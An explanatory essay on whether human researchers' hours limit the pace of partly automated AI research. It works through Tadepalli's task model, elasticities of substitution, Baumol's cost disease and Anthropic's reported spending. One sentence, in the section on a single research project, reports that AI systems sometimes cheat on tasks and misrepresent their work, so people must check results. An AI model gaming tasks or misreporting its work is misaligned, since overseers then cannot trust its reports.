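# Human researchers as the limiting input when AI research is partly automated

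## A few thousand researchers, and AI workers that can be copied

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their researchers look for ways to make the next model better or cheaper, such as new training methods, better data, and code that gets more out of the same chips. Until recently people did almost all of this work. AI systems now do a good part of it, and a lab can run as many copies of an AI system as its computing power allows, but it cannot copy its staff. How much that difference matters depends on the work AI still can't do. If people must do some of the research, the working hours of only a few thousand researchers may limit how fast the rest of it moves.

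Much of the interest in partly automated AI research comes from the possibility that it could lead to self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in staff or computing power. This would happen through a loop in which better AI does more of the research and the research yields better AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models that loop with a fixed number of human researchers, a fixed stock of chips, and a line between the tasks AI can and can't do. Most of the terms below fit that model, but an ordinary piece of research is an easier place to start.

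### One project, from question to decision

Suppose a team at a lab suspects that its models would handle long programming jobs better if more of the training data showed people fixing their own mistakes. Somebody has to choose this idea, out of dozens, to test on the lab's chips. Somebody has to design the test, probably a few small training runs, since a full-size one costs too much. Then there is code to write, runs to launch, and a bug to find when the numbers look odd. The runs take some days. A person then reads the results and judges whether the gain is real and would hold at full scale, and the lab either uses the new data in its next big model or drops the idea.

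AI already does several of these steps, most clearly coding. Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Results in debugging are more mixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. AI can also contribute to the choice of question, since in some situations it predicts better than experts which ideas will work. But the same systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, so somebody has to check the result before the lab commits to a training run of three months or more based on it.

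Research is partly automated when AI can do some of the tasks and people must still do the rest, the human-only tasks. Which tasks are human-only depends on what AI can do at a given date. The line is blurry in places, because a task that AI performs but a person has to verify still takes human time.

If the project used to take a researcher 100 hours and AI can now do 80 of them (the code, the monitoring, the ordinary bugs, a first analysis), the automated share, α, is 0.8. This share weights each task by the human time it needs, so a hard task can count for more than many trivial ones. These figures are illustrative, and real ones are scarce. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own measure, by which AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. That measure is based on how much supervision the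 work got, so it doesn't convert into a share of human hours.

AI labour is the work that AI systems supply on the automated tasks. When the lab has little of it, those 80 hours of work take a while, and running more copies speeds the project up. When the lab has plenty, the 80 hours shrink towards zero, but the researcher still has to spend 20 hours on each project. The researcher can then finish five projects in the time that one used to take, and ten times as many copies would not add a sixth. Human hours are now the binding input, the one whose shortage sets the pace, so adding more of the other inputs has little effect. The most research a fixed staff can produce at a given automated share is the human ceiling, which for this lab is five times the old output. If AI then learned to do ten of the remaining 20 hours, the ceiling would double.

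Running more experiments can partly make up for hurried thinking about which ones to run, but the fivefold figure assumes it can't. A lab with spare chips, for example, might test forty mediocre ideas instead of working out which four deserve a test. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. The example sets σ to 0, which means no substitution is possible. At any value below 1, the tasks are complements, and a shortage of work on one still holds back overall progress. Tadepalli treats research tasks as complements and uses a value of 0.61, which raises the ceiling well above fivefold but doesn't remove it.

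The claim is that AI labour multiplies with computing power and with every improvement that lets the same chips run more copies, while human staff does not. Extra copies also can't make up for an ability that every copy lacks. Tadepalli illustrates this with the implausible idea that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. As AI labour grows, the pace of research therefore comes to depend on the hours that people can give to the remaining human-only tasks.

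### How many people, and how many copies

Anthropic employed about 5,300 people on 30 September 2026, according to the newsletter thezvi, which cites page 228 of the company's S-1, the filing for its stock-market listing. It had roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The OpenAI figure is older and less certain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount in 2026* (2026) gives about 4,500 in March and a plan for about 8,000 by the end of the year, but it relies on a Financial Times report that cited two unnamed people. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and has no listing document of its own.

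Both totals include people who are not researchers, such as administrative staff at Anthropic and salespeople among OpenAI's planned hires, so they are best read as upper bounds on the research staff. For researchers alone, Chan and colleagues give only an order of magnitude. They write that frontier companies employ "thousands of researchers", which could mean thousands at each company or thousands in total. Chan's coauthors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who should know roughly how many researchers their own companies employ.

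Chan and colleagues estimate that a single developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, far more than these few thousand people. This assumes that AI systems have reached expert level at AI research and have running costs like today's. OpenAI alone has the chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (the short fragments of words in which AI models produce text and code) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or about one working day. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Because a day's work might take ten times more or fewer tokens, Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million, and "at least millions" refers to its low end.

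These estimates are very uncertain. The models that used half a million tokens per run were not expert researchers, and an expert-level system might need to think for much longer to do a day's work. The ten trillion tokens are also everything OpenAI could generate, and a company with customers will not use all of its capacity for its own research. But AI workers would outnumber OpenAI's staff even under conservative assumptions. If the low estimate of 2 million is right and the lab uses 1% of its capacity for research, it would have 20,000 AI workers, more than four for every person OpenAI employed in March, including salespeople. With the central estimate and full capacity, it would have over 4,000 per employee.

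A less obvious problem is that the estimate describes a time when AI is expert at every part of AI research. No tasks would then require humans, so human hours would not limit progress. For the claim about partial automation, the number has to be read more modestly, as roughly how much AI labour the same chips could supply on the tasks AI has already mastered.

Tadepalli's model gives a way to check whether that is enough to make people the scarce input. If a lab spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks, each task gets less of it, and past some automated share the lab does better by sending people back to help with work that AI can do. This crossover comes at a share of X/(L + X), where X is AI labour in researcher-equivalents and L is the number of researchers, so it is one half when the two are equal. Below the crossover, human hours on the remaining tasks are the scarcer input.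 Above it, people and AI are interchangeable at the margin, and the lab is short of research labour of either kind. With 4,500 researchers, the crossover comes at about 82% for the 20,000 AI workers of the harsh calculation and beyond 99.9% for the 20 million of the generous one.

The imbalance also tends to grow. Chan and colleagues estimate that, at full automation, efficiency gains at the current pace would enlarge the automated workforce a hundredfold over months or years, an expansion that took the population of researchers in the United States seven decades. The time range is wide because estimates of how fast the price of a given AI capability falls run from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and part of that fall comes from better hardware. Lab spending suggests a similar imbalance, though the evidence is looser. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped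 $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $3.152 billion on personnel and $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, though neither figure is for research alone.

### People, hours and elapsed time

The term "headcount" covers several limits that a lab would have to ease in different ways. The most obvious is the number of people, which a lab can increase by hiring.

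A lab can increase the hours its researchers spend on human-only tasks without hiring anyone. For example, a lab with 1,000 researchers who work eight hours a day and spend a quarter of that time on human-only tasks has 2,000 hours a day for those tasks. If the researchers hand enough of their automatable work to AI to spend half the day on human-only tasks, the total doubles to 4,000. This redeployment works to the extent that the researchers are good at the remaining tasks, and an engineer who writes excellent code may not know which research question to pursue.

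Projects are also delayed by decision latency, the usual term for the time work waits for a person to read, think and decide. Suppose someone on the training-data project takes two days to absorb each set of results and choose the next experiment. If the project needs ten such decisions, each depending on the one before, it will take at least twenty days, whether the lab has ten people or ten thousand. More staff would let the lab run more projects at once, but wouldn't finish any single project sooner. Faster decisions wouldn't shorten other waits, such as a three-month training run.

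Chan and colleagues remark that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. Both cases yield the same amount of work in person-hours, but a lab with a tenth of the people would drop most of its projects and could run the rest at their usual speed, while a lab whose people were ten times slower would keep every project and finish them all late. The difference hardly matters when research consists of many independent attempts. If it is a long chain of decisions, nearly all the harm comes from slowness, and hiring more people does little to offset it.

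Tadepalli's model does not distinguish between these cases. Human labour in the model is a single stock, L, which the lab divides among all the tasks at once, and no task has to wait for another to finish. The closest the model comes to penalising parallel work is a parameter for duplicated effort, which means that doubling research output less than doubles the rate of progress. Evidence that a lab can raise L, by hiring or redeploying people, therefore doesn't show whether the lab would finish research sooner or only run more projects at once.

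There are three views on whether human researchers will be the limiting input. Some people think human hours will hold back progress for as long as any important task stays human-only, because research tasks are complements and labs can add AI copies far faster than staff. Others accept this reasoning but expect the limit to matter only briefly, because each new generation of models takes over more of the remaining tasks and allows faster progress. A third group thinks labs will run short of something else first, most likely computing power for experiments, in which case additional researchers, human or AI, would mostly be waiting for chips.

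## The case that human hours become the limit

Research is probably less rigid than the training-data example, in which output could never exceed five times the old rate, because people can often work around a busy colleague. In a stronger version of the argument, labs can partly work around a shortage of human judgement, but output is still capped. Tadepalli's model is the clearest statement of this version, although Tadepalli built it for a wider question and thinks slow growth in AI labour is a more likely obstacle to self-sustaining acceleration.

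### Deriving the ceiling

Tadepalli pictures AI research as a continuous range of tasks, none of which a lab can skip. AI can do a share α of them and people must do the rest. The lab spreads its L researchers and its AI labour X over the tasks in whatever way yields the most research. If AI labour is plentiful, the best plan is to take every researcher off the automated tasks, so that each automated task gets X/α of work and each human-only task gets L/(1 − α). Research capacity, R, is then

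R = [α(X/α)^(−p) + (1 − α)(L/(1 − α))^(−p)]^(−1/p), with p = (1 − σ)/σ.

R is an average of the work that the tasks receive, and σ determines the kind of average. When σ is below 1, p is positive, and tasks that receive little work lower the average sharply. At σ = 0.5, p equals 1 and R is the harmonic mean, which is also the correct average for speeds over equal distances. A driver who covers half the distance at 50 km/h and the other half instantly averages only 100 km/h. Computer scientists use the same arithmetic in Amdahl's law, which gives the gain from speeding up one part of a system.

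To find the ceiling, let AI labour grow without limit. The work on each automated task, X/α, becomes infinite, and an infinite quantity raised to a negative power is zero, so the first term in the brackets disappears. That leaves

R = [(1 − α)(L/(1 − α))^(−p)]^(−1/p).

Applying the outer power to each factor inside the brackets gives

R = (1 − α)^(−1/p) × L/(1 − α).

Since 1/p equals σ/(1 − σ), the two powers of (1 − α) combine into −1/(1 − σ), and the result is

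human ceiling = L(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

In the second-to-last line, the factor L/(1 − α) comes from concentrating the staff. If AI can do 80% of the tasks, the same people can all move to the other 20%, and each of those tasks gets five times as much human work. Researchers who stay on tasks that AI can do add nothing here, so a lab that doesn't move them has a lower limit. The other factor is how much unlimited work on the automated tasks raises total output. At σ = 0.5 this factor is also five, so the combined gain is 25-fold. As σ approaches 0 it shrinks to 1, which leaves the fivefold limit of the simple example.

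The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what the same staff would produce without AI.

| σ | α = 50% | α = 80% | α = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | 62 | 366 |
| 0.83 | 59 | 12,900 | 763,000 |

Every entry is finite, as the claim requires, but the entries vary so much that a lab learns very little from knowing only that a ceiling exists. The lab would have to consider a limit of ten times current output in every plan it makes, but it would probably never notice a limit of 763,000 times.

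Each halving of the human-only share also multiplies the ceiling by the same factor, 5.9 at σ = 0.61. Going from 80% to 90% automation therefore raises the ceiling by the same factor as going from zero to 50%. A lab that has automated most of its research still has most of the possible gains ahead of it, and they come from automating the few tasks that AI can't yet do.

### With a limited number of AI workers

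No lab has unlimited AI labour, so actual capacity lies below the ceiling. Putting finite values of X into the same formula, with σ at 0.61, gives these multiples of L:

| AI workers per researcher | α = 50% | α = 80% | α = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 9.9 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 33 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 52 | 207 |
| unlimited | 5.9 | 62 | 366 |

The left-hand column fits the claim very well. When AI can do half the tasks, ten AI workers per researcher bring the lab to 4.3 times its old capacity, nearly three quarters of the way to the ceiling. From there, doubling the AI labour would add about 11% to capacity, while doubling the number of researchers would add about 71%.

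The right-hand column fits this case less well. With 90% of tasks automated and ten AI workers per researcher, capacity is 11L, the sum of the researchers and the AI workers. Such a lab runs out of AI labour long before it reaches the ceiling of 366. Researchers become the main constraint only once there are hundreds of AI workers for each of them.

It is uncertain which column and row describe a real lab. A lab with 4,500 researchers and the conservative count of 20,000 AI workers would reach about 3.6 times its old capacity at α = 50% and 5.4 times at 90%. With Chan and colleagues' central estimate of 20 million AI workers, it would reach about 290 times at 90%, close to four fifths of the ceiling. So the case for a human limit at high levels of automation also depends on labs having AI labour on the scale that Chan and colleagues describe and using it for research.

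### Why a higher plateau still means slower progress

Even the smaller multiples in these tables would be remarkable, but a limit on the rate of research would still matter. Ideas get harder to find, so a lab that held steady at six times the old rate would make slower progress over time. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

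In the model, the growth rate of AI technology is

growth rate = δR^λ / A^β,

where A is the level of the technology, δ is a constant, λ (at most 1) allows for duplicated effort, and β, which is positive, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI labour becomes abundant while α stays where it is. R rises to the human ceiling and stops. A goes on rising, so the bottom of the fraction grows while the top stays the same, and the growth rate falls.

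With β = 1, chosen only for simplicity, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the last. If the first doubling at the ceiling takes six months, the second takes a year and the third two years. A ceiling ten times higher would make each doubling up to ten times quicker, but each would still take twice as long as the last. The lab gets a burst of fast progress followed by a slowdown, and better or cheaper AI on the tasks already automated does not prevent the slowdown.

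A rise in α could prevent this by raising the ceiling, but only if the human-only share shrinks quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty of ideas.

### The same argument about whole economies

Tadepalli adapted the task model from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017), which examines what happens when machines take over part of a country's production and part of its research. The 2017 model has ordinary capital where Tadepalli's has AI labour. As the economy grows, capital accumulates faster than the number of researchers, so each researcher eventually has an enormous amount of machinery. If research tasks are complements, the output of ideas then depends on the number of researchers, the scarcest input, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the automated share. This product is Tadepalli's human ceiling.

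Aghion and colleagues concluded that a one-off wave of automation leaves a country with a larger stock of ideas than it would otherwise have had, but doesn't change its long-run growth rate as long as ideas get harder to find. The results differ without complementarity. At σ = 1, a single wave of automation raises growth permanently. Above 1, growth explodes even with no further automation, because the economy no longer needs researchers and can grow by accumulating machines. They give this as one reason to treat values below 1 as the natural case, presumably because economies have been accumulating machines for two centuries without such an explosion.

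The 2017 paper also shows that a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth indefinitely if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, because the researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Its argument therefore supports a human limit if automation stalls, but only a much weaker one if automation continues.

Both of the Joneses have since developed the argument, Benjamin for individual research fields and Charles for the economy as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a research group that spends a fixed budget on machines and human hours. The machines include microscopes, telescopes and centrifuges as well as AI. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) reduced the model to three questions that anyone making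 a claim about AI in some field has to answer: what share of the research tasks AI can do, how good it is at them, and how strongly the tasks depend on one another.

Most of his worked examples set σ at 0.5 (θ = −1 in his notation) and assume that a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, roughly the share in American and OECD statistics. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, progress would speed up by a factor of 2.25. If AI did only half of the non-human tasks and equipment such as telescopes did the rest, the factor would fall to 1.44. The gains are small because people still do everything they did before.

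The returns become large only when AI also takes over human tasks. If infinitely capable machines take over a quarter of what researchers now do, progress is up to 4 times faster, and if they take over 90%, it is up to 225 times faster. For a tenfold acceleration, AI has to take over about half of the human tasks, however capable it is at the others. Automation also has limited returns if the machines do not become more productive. In an example where machines start with half of all tasks, giving them the rest at their existing productivity speeds up progress by only 2.25 times.

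As machines get better, Benjamin Jones's group can move money from machines to people and hire more of them, which a lab with a fixed staff cannot do. In the first example, spending on people rises from two thirds of the budget to nearly all of it, which gives the group 50% more human hours. Without that hiring, the factor of 2.25 would be 1.5. A lab that cannot find more researchers is therefore worse off than his figures suggest.

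Those figures also cover research of every kind, and he expects the results to differ between fields. He considers an enormous acceleration possible in pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work. Drug development and particle physics would gain much less because their experiments take a long time. AI research involves writing code, like software design, but also expensive runs, like particle physics, so it isn't obvious which example fits it better.

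### Evidence from past automation

The historical evidence comes from Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), who studied the American economy since 1950 in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They call tasks "weak links" when σ is below 1. In that case, with a finite list of equally weighted tasks, if every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. Their main historical finding is that machines improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs, and that most growth came from shifting more tasks to machines.

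Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving at their actual pace but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Between 1950 and 2023, total factor productivity in private businesses, the part of output that extra workers and capital don't explain, would have grown 87% less. A fixed ceiling on automation would have slowed growth this much even with computers and combine harvesters getting better every year, because they couldn't have spread to new tasks.

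The 87% depends partly on the theory's assumptions, though. Jones and Tonetti assumed a σ of 0.3 for their baseline results, and a higher value would make the frozen tasks less of an obstacle. They also had no record of which tasks firms automated in which year, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research to compile one, a step they describe as heroic. Their result shows that weak links can account for seventy years of data, but not that the links are as weak as the model assumes.

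Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth accelerates for at least fifty years but still reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the extreme case, where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are automated. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) makes the same point about research. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

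The forecasts are less certain than the mechanism. Jones and Tonetti mark their March 2026 version as preliminary and warn that the numbers may change. Earlier that month, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cited their paper as forecasting output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to weak links, which the economists regard as a serious constraint. The same seems true of disagreements about AI research. Two people can agree on how many copies a lab can run and which tasks AI can do, and still disagree tenfold about the result because they assume different values of σ.

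### How low is σ?

Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between the tasks of AI research. Tadepalli acknowledges this and borrows a value of 0.61 from GATE, a model of AI automation and the economy built by the research organisation Epoch AI. Other models of AI-driven growth use 0.5 and 0.67. All of these values are based on estimates of how easily whole economies replace labour with capital, not of how easily a lab can make up for poor research judgement by running more experiments.

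The top of the 0 to 0.83 range is the upper bound that GATE uses. The bottom reflects 2025 work by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu on how easily AI companies substitute between research staff and computing power. They got −0.10, statistically no different from zero, when they counted only experiments at the scale of frontier models, but 2.58 when they counted all research computing. The second figure is far above 1, and values above 1 imply no human ceiling. Tadepalli treats both results as indirect evidence because they concern the chips that run experiments, while the model concerns the chips that run AI workers. Still, it is uncomfortable that the closest available data on AI companies support opposite conclusions depending on which computing is counted.

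Jones and Tonetti give a reason to think 0.61 is too high. Economists' estimates of how easily capital replaces labour include the effect of firms moving whole tasks from people to machines. The elasticity between tasks holds the assignment of tasks fixed, so it should be lower. The average estimate for capital and labour in one survey of the literature is 0.3, and more recent studies they cite give values between 0.4 and 0.7. They take 0.3 as their baseline. They also point out that computers' share of private business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% in recent years, while computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a larger share of their income on it as it got cheaper.

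If the same reasoning holds inside AI labs, the human limit is much tighter than Tadepalli's baseline implies. At σ = 0.3 and 90% automation, the ceiling is 27 times the old capacity instead of 366 times. But a value that fits the average of all American industries could easily be wrong for AI research, which has little in common with cutting hair or building houses.

The evidence closest to research itself is a 2019 study in which Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated the strength of bottlenecks separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Tasks appeared to be complements in every field, and the median estimate corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. These estimates are more relevant to research than national statistics are, but they come from variation in who worked on a project, so they are evidence about how far strong colleagues make up for weak ones. In 2019 there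 was no way to study the separate question of whether a thousand competent AI workers can make up for a missing human decision.

Benjamin Jones also suggests checking whether progress took off when some important research task became vastly easier. Inverting a large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in about a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He takes this as strong evidence of tight bottlenecks. It is certainly evidence against the idea that speed at one task carries over to all the others, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of σ. If inverting matrices made up 5% of an economist's work, making it instantaneous would raise output by about 11% at σ = 0.5 and by about 35% at σ = 0.83. Neither gain would look like an explosion, so the example is no help in distinguishing a low ceiling from one so high that it hardly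 matters.

A proper measurement looks possible. Benjamin Jones suggests using benchmarks that break real research into many small tasks, each graded separately. One such benchmark, PaperBench, divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks. Experimenters could vary how well individual tasks are done and measure how much the final result suffers. However, replicating a paper doesn't involve choosing what to study, which is among the tasks people are most likely to keep.

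Until somebody does this, the strength of the case depends on a value of σ borrowed from elsewhere. If σ is 0.3, a lab with 1,000 AI workers per researcher and 90% of its tasks automated would raise its research capacity by about 10% by hiring 10% more researchers, and more AI labour would be worthless. At 0.61, the same hiring would add about 7%, so people would still be the scarcer input. At 0.83, it would add only about 2%, and the lab would do better to buy more chips.

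## Why a researcher's hour becomes more valuable as other tasks get cheaper

A lab that gains more from 10% more staff than from 10% more AI labour should be willing to pay extra for the staff. So if human hours are becoming the limit, researchers' pay should rise, and people should probably take a growing share of research spending. Readers can look for both trends in Anthropic's stock-market filing. This reasoning dates from the 1960s, when it was first applied to the finances of orchestras.

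### Baumol's cost disease

William Baumol and William Bowen argued in *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966) that orchestras and theatres kept running short of money while the rest of the economy got richer because technology does very little to reduce the labour a live performance takes. A half-hour string quartet took four musicians half an hour in 1800 and still does. A factory worker makes far more in an hour than in 1800, and factories pay far higher wages. An orchestra has to raise its pay too, or its musicians will eventually take other jobs. Since it gets no more music out of each hour, every pay rise adds directly to the cost of a concert. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, or the Baumol effect.

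Baumol extended the argument to a whole economy in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). In his model, productivity rises steadily in one sector but not in the other, and both pay the same wage. The cost of the stagnant sector's output then rises without limit relative to the other's. If people want the two outputs in fixed proportions, more and more workers have to move to the stagnant sector, and growth falls towards zero.

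Coey (2025) gives a simple example with houses and code. Each worker can make one unit of either, and people want exactly one unit of code per house, so L workers start by making L/2 of each. Coding productivity then grows without limit while construction productivity stays constant. Workers move into construction until nearly all of them build houses, and output approaches L of each good, which is only twice the starting amount. Human labor sets the same twofold limit when AI can do half the tasks and σ is 0. Growth also fades without fixed proportions, as long as the elasticity of substitution between the two goods is below 1.

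### A lab where code becomes cheap

At Anthropic, coding looks a lot like the fast sector. Mint reports that the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The volume of code is a poor measure of useful work, but writing it clearly takes much less of an engineer's time. Deciding which experiment to run has surely sped up far less.

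The earlier training-data project has 80 hours of work that AI can do and 20 hours of human judgement. If a researcher costs $500 an hour, the project costs $50,000 without AI, and judgement accounts for a fifth of that. If AI does the 80 hours for $400, the total falls to $10,400 and judgement makes up 96% of it, although the researcher's speed and hourly rate haven't changed.

Pay is likely to rise as well. If a finished project is worth $50,000 to the lab, an hour of the researcher's time used to bring in $500. Now 20 hours and $400 of computing produce the same project, so an hour brings in $2,480, and the lab gains by hiring at any rate below that. (This assumes that the lab has plenty of equally good projects waiting, which won't stay true forever.)

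The term "cost disease" fits the lab less well than the orchestra. The orchestra has to pay its musicians more because wages have risen elsewhere, even though an hour of their work produces the same music as before. The lab pays more for an hour that now produces five times as much research. Even if the researcher's pay rose enough to absorb the whole gain, the project would cost only what it did before AI.

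### What one more hour adds

The fivefold gain again assumes that σ is 0. With a σ of 0.61 and half the tasks automated, Tadepalli's formula for research capacity becomes

R = [0.5(2X)^(−p) + 0.5(2L)^(−p)]^(−1/p), with p = 0.39/0.61 = 0.639.

Suppose human hours, L, rise by 1%. The second term in the brackets falls by p%. The whole sum falls by p% times that term's share of the sum, and the outer power of −1/p turns this fall into a rise in R, cancelling the p. The percentage gain in R is therefore just the human term's share of the sum:

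gain = (2L)^(−p) / [(2X)^(−p) + (2L)^(−p)] = 1 / [1 + (X/L)^(−0.639)].

When AI labour equals the staff, X/L is 1 and a 1% rise in staff raises R by 1/2 of 1%, or 0.50%. When AI labour is ten times the staff, 10^(−0.639) is 0.229, so the gain is 1/1.229 of 1%, or 0.81%. At a thousand times, (X/L)^(−0.639) falls to 0.012 and the gain is 0.99%. Raising both inputs by 1% raises R by 1%, so a 1% rise in AI labour alone adds the remainder of that 1%.

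| AI workers per researcher | Gain from 1% more human hours | Gain from 1% more AI labour | Output added by one more researcher (1 = without AI) | AI workers who would add as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.50% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.81% | 0.19% | 3.5 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 0.99% | 0.01% | 5.7 | 83,000 |

The last column shows the Baumol effect, in which the value of a human hour rises without limit relative to an hour of AI labour. But the column before it levels off, because one more researcher never adds more than 5.9 times what they would have added without AI, which is the human ceiling per researcher at this automated share. Once a lab is close to that ceiling, further drops in the price of AI give it no reason to raise pay unless the automated share rises or its research earns more money.

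If a lab pays people and AI labour an hourly rate equal to what the last hour of each adds, the percentages are also people's share of its total labour spending, which is 50%, 81% and 99% in the three rows.

Cheaper AI raises people's share of spending, but automating more tasks lowers it, so the share isn't a clean test of whether people are the limit. At ten AI workers per researcher, raising the automated share of tasks from 50% to 80% cuts people's share of spending from 81% to 31%, because AI then does most of the tasks and isn't yet abundant on them. At a thousand AI workers per researcher, the same step cuts it only from 99% to 90%. A rising share for people therefore fits a lab whose AI gets cheaper faster than it learns new tasks. A falling share could mean that the human limit is loosening, or that people were never the limit.

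### Anthropic's accounts

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that research staff, including their equity, made up 29% to 49% of the development cost of the models whose costs it broke down, which date from before AI did much research. If AI labour has since become abundant on a fairly stable set of tasks, the staff share should now be above that range.

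Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, up 486% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes. That implies about $0.54 billion in the first half of 2025. Computing expenses grew more slowly, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. Personnel's share of the combined total rose from 19% to 26%, as predicted.

Much of that computing serves customers, though. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and the company's own use of Claude accounted for at least $5.93 billion of the 2026 figure and at least $1.20 billion of the 2025 figure. Most of the personnel expense is stock. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that stock compensation rose from $286 million to $2.2 billion. The shares below are calculated from these figures.

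| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel, including stock | $0.54bn | $3.15bn |
| Personnel, without stock | $0.25bn | $0.95bn |
| Computing for training, research and internal use | $1.20bn | $5.93bn |
| People's share of personnel and research computing | 31% | 35% |
| The same, leaving out stock | 17% | 14% |

The increase in people's share of spending comes entirely from stock. Without stock, their share fell, because spending on research computing grew almost fivefold while the rest of the personnel bill grew less than fourfold. It would be wrong to exclude stock altogether, since employees clearly regard it as pay, but the apparent evidence that researchers' time became more valuable depends on how one values shares whose price was rising rapidly.

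OnlyCFO calculated in *Anthropic's S-1* that the company's gross margin would have been about 55.5% if half its research and development spending had counted as a cost of revenue. That implies research and development spending of roughly $9.7 billion for the half-year. Personnel expenses also cover salespeople, lawyers and everyone else, but even if every employee had been a researcher, people would have accounted for only about 32% of that spending. This is near the bottom of the earlier range of 29% to 49%, although Cottier and colleagues measured the cost of individual models, not a company's whole research budget.

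Recorded stock costs, however, are too low. Anthropic also pays employees in restricted stock units, which turn into shares over time, and accounting rules kept their cost out of the books until the listing. NDTV Profit reports that a listing on 30 June would have added $2.9 billion at once. Counting all of that in the first half of 2026 would raise people's share from 35% to about half, though some of it belongs to earlier periods.

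More recent figures suggest the opposite. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that computing expenses for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from a year earlier. That makes a total of about $18.8 billion, so computing cost more in the third quarter than in the whole first half. Personnel expenses would have had to reach about $3.5 billion that quarter to keep pace.

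Spending data from other companies are of little help. Epoch AI collected figures from the listing documents of two Chinese AI developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. In 2025, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research computing, so staff made up 25% of the two items combined. Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million, which puts staff at 28%. Epoch AI also lists Anthropic's 2025 staff costs as $2.9 billion, which would be 41%. But the $2.9 billion exactly equals estimated total expenses minus computing, so it probably includes much besides pay.

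Shares of a company's total costs are even less informative. Computing made up 58% of Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 ($7.33 billion of $12.65 billion), according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The share would have been 66% without the $1.5 billion legal settlement mentioned in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*.

The more basic problem is that Tadepalli's prediction concerns spending on people and the chips that run AI workers, while the $5.93 billion also pays for training and experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small part of research computing at three companies, but that doesn't show how much of the rest goes to experiments. People get 84% of the spending that the model describes if a tenth of Anthropic's research computing runs Claude as a researcher, and 52% if half does. In *The Economics of Recursive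 Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) count the division of research budgets between people, data, experiments and running AI among the biggest unknowns, and ask the labs to publish it. Until a lab does, its total computing bill can't confirm or refute the prediction.

### Other reasons for high pay

Pay per person is a more direct measure than a share of spending. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts Anthropic's personnel costs at more than $100,000 per person per month. The growth since 2025 is less certain because headcount figures exist for only a few dates. If the workforce grew smoothly between those dates, it was about 2.8 times as large in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Personnel expenses rose 5.9-fold, so the cost per person roughly doubled. Excluding stock, it rose by somewhat more than a third,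 which is a large raise but far smaller than the 3.5-fold or 5.7-fold gains in the model.

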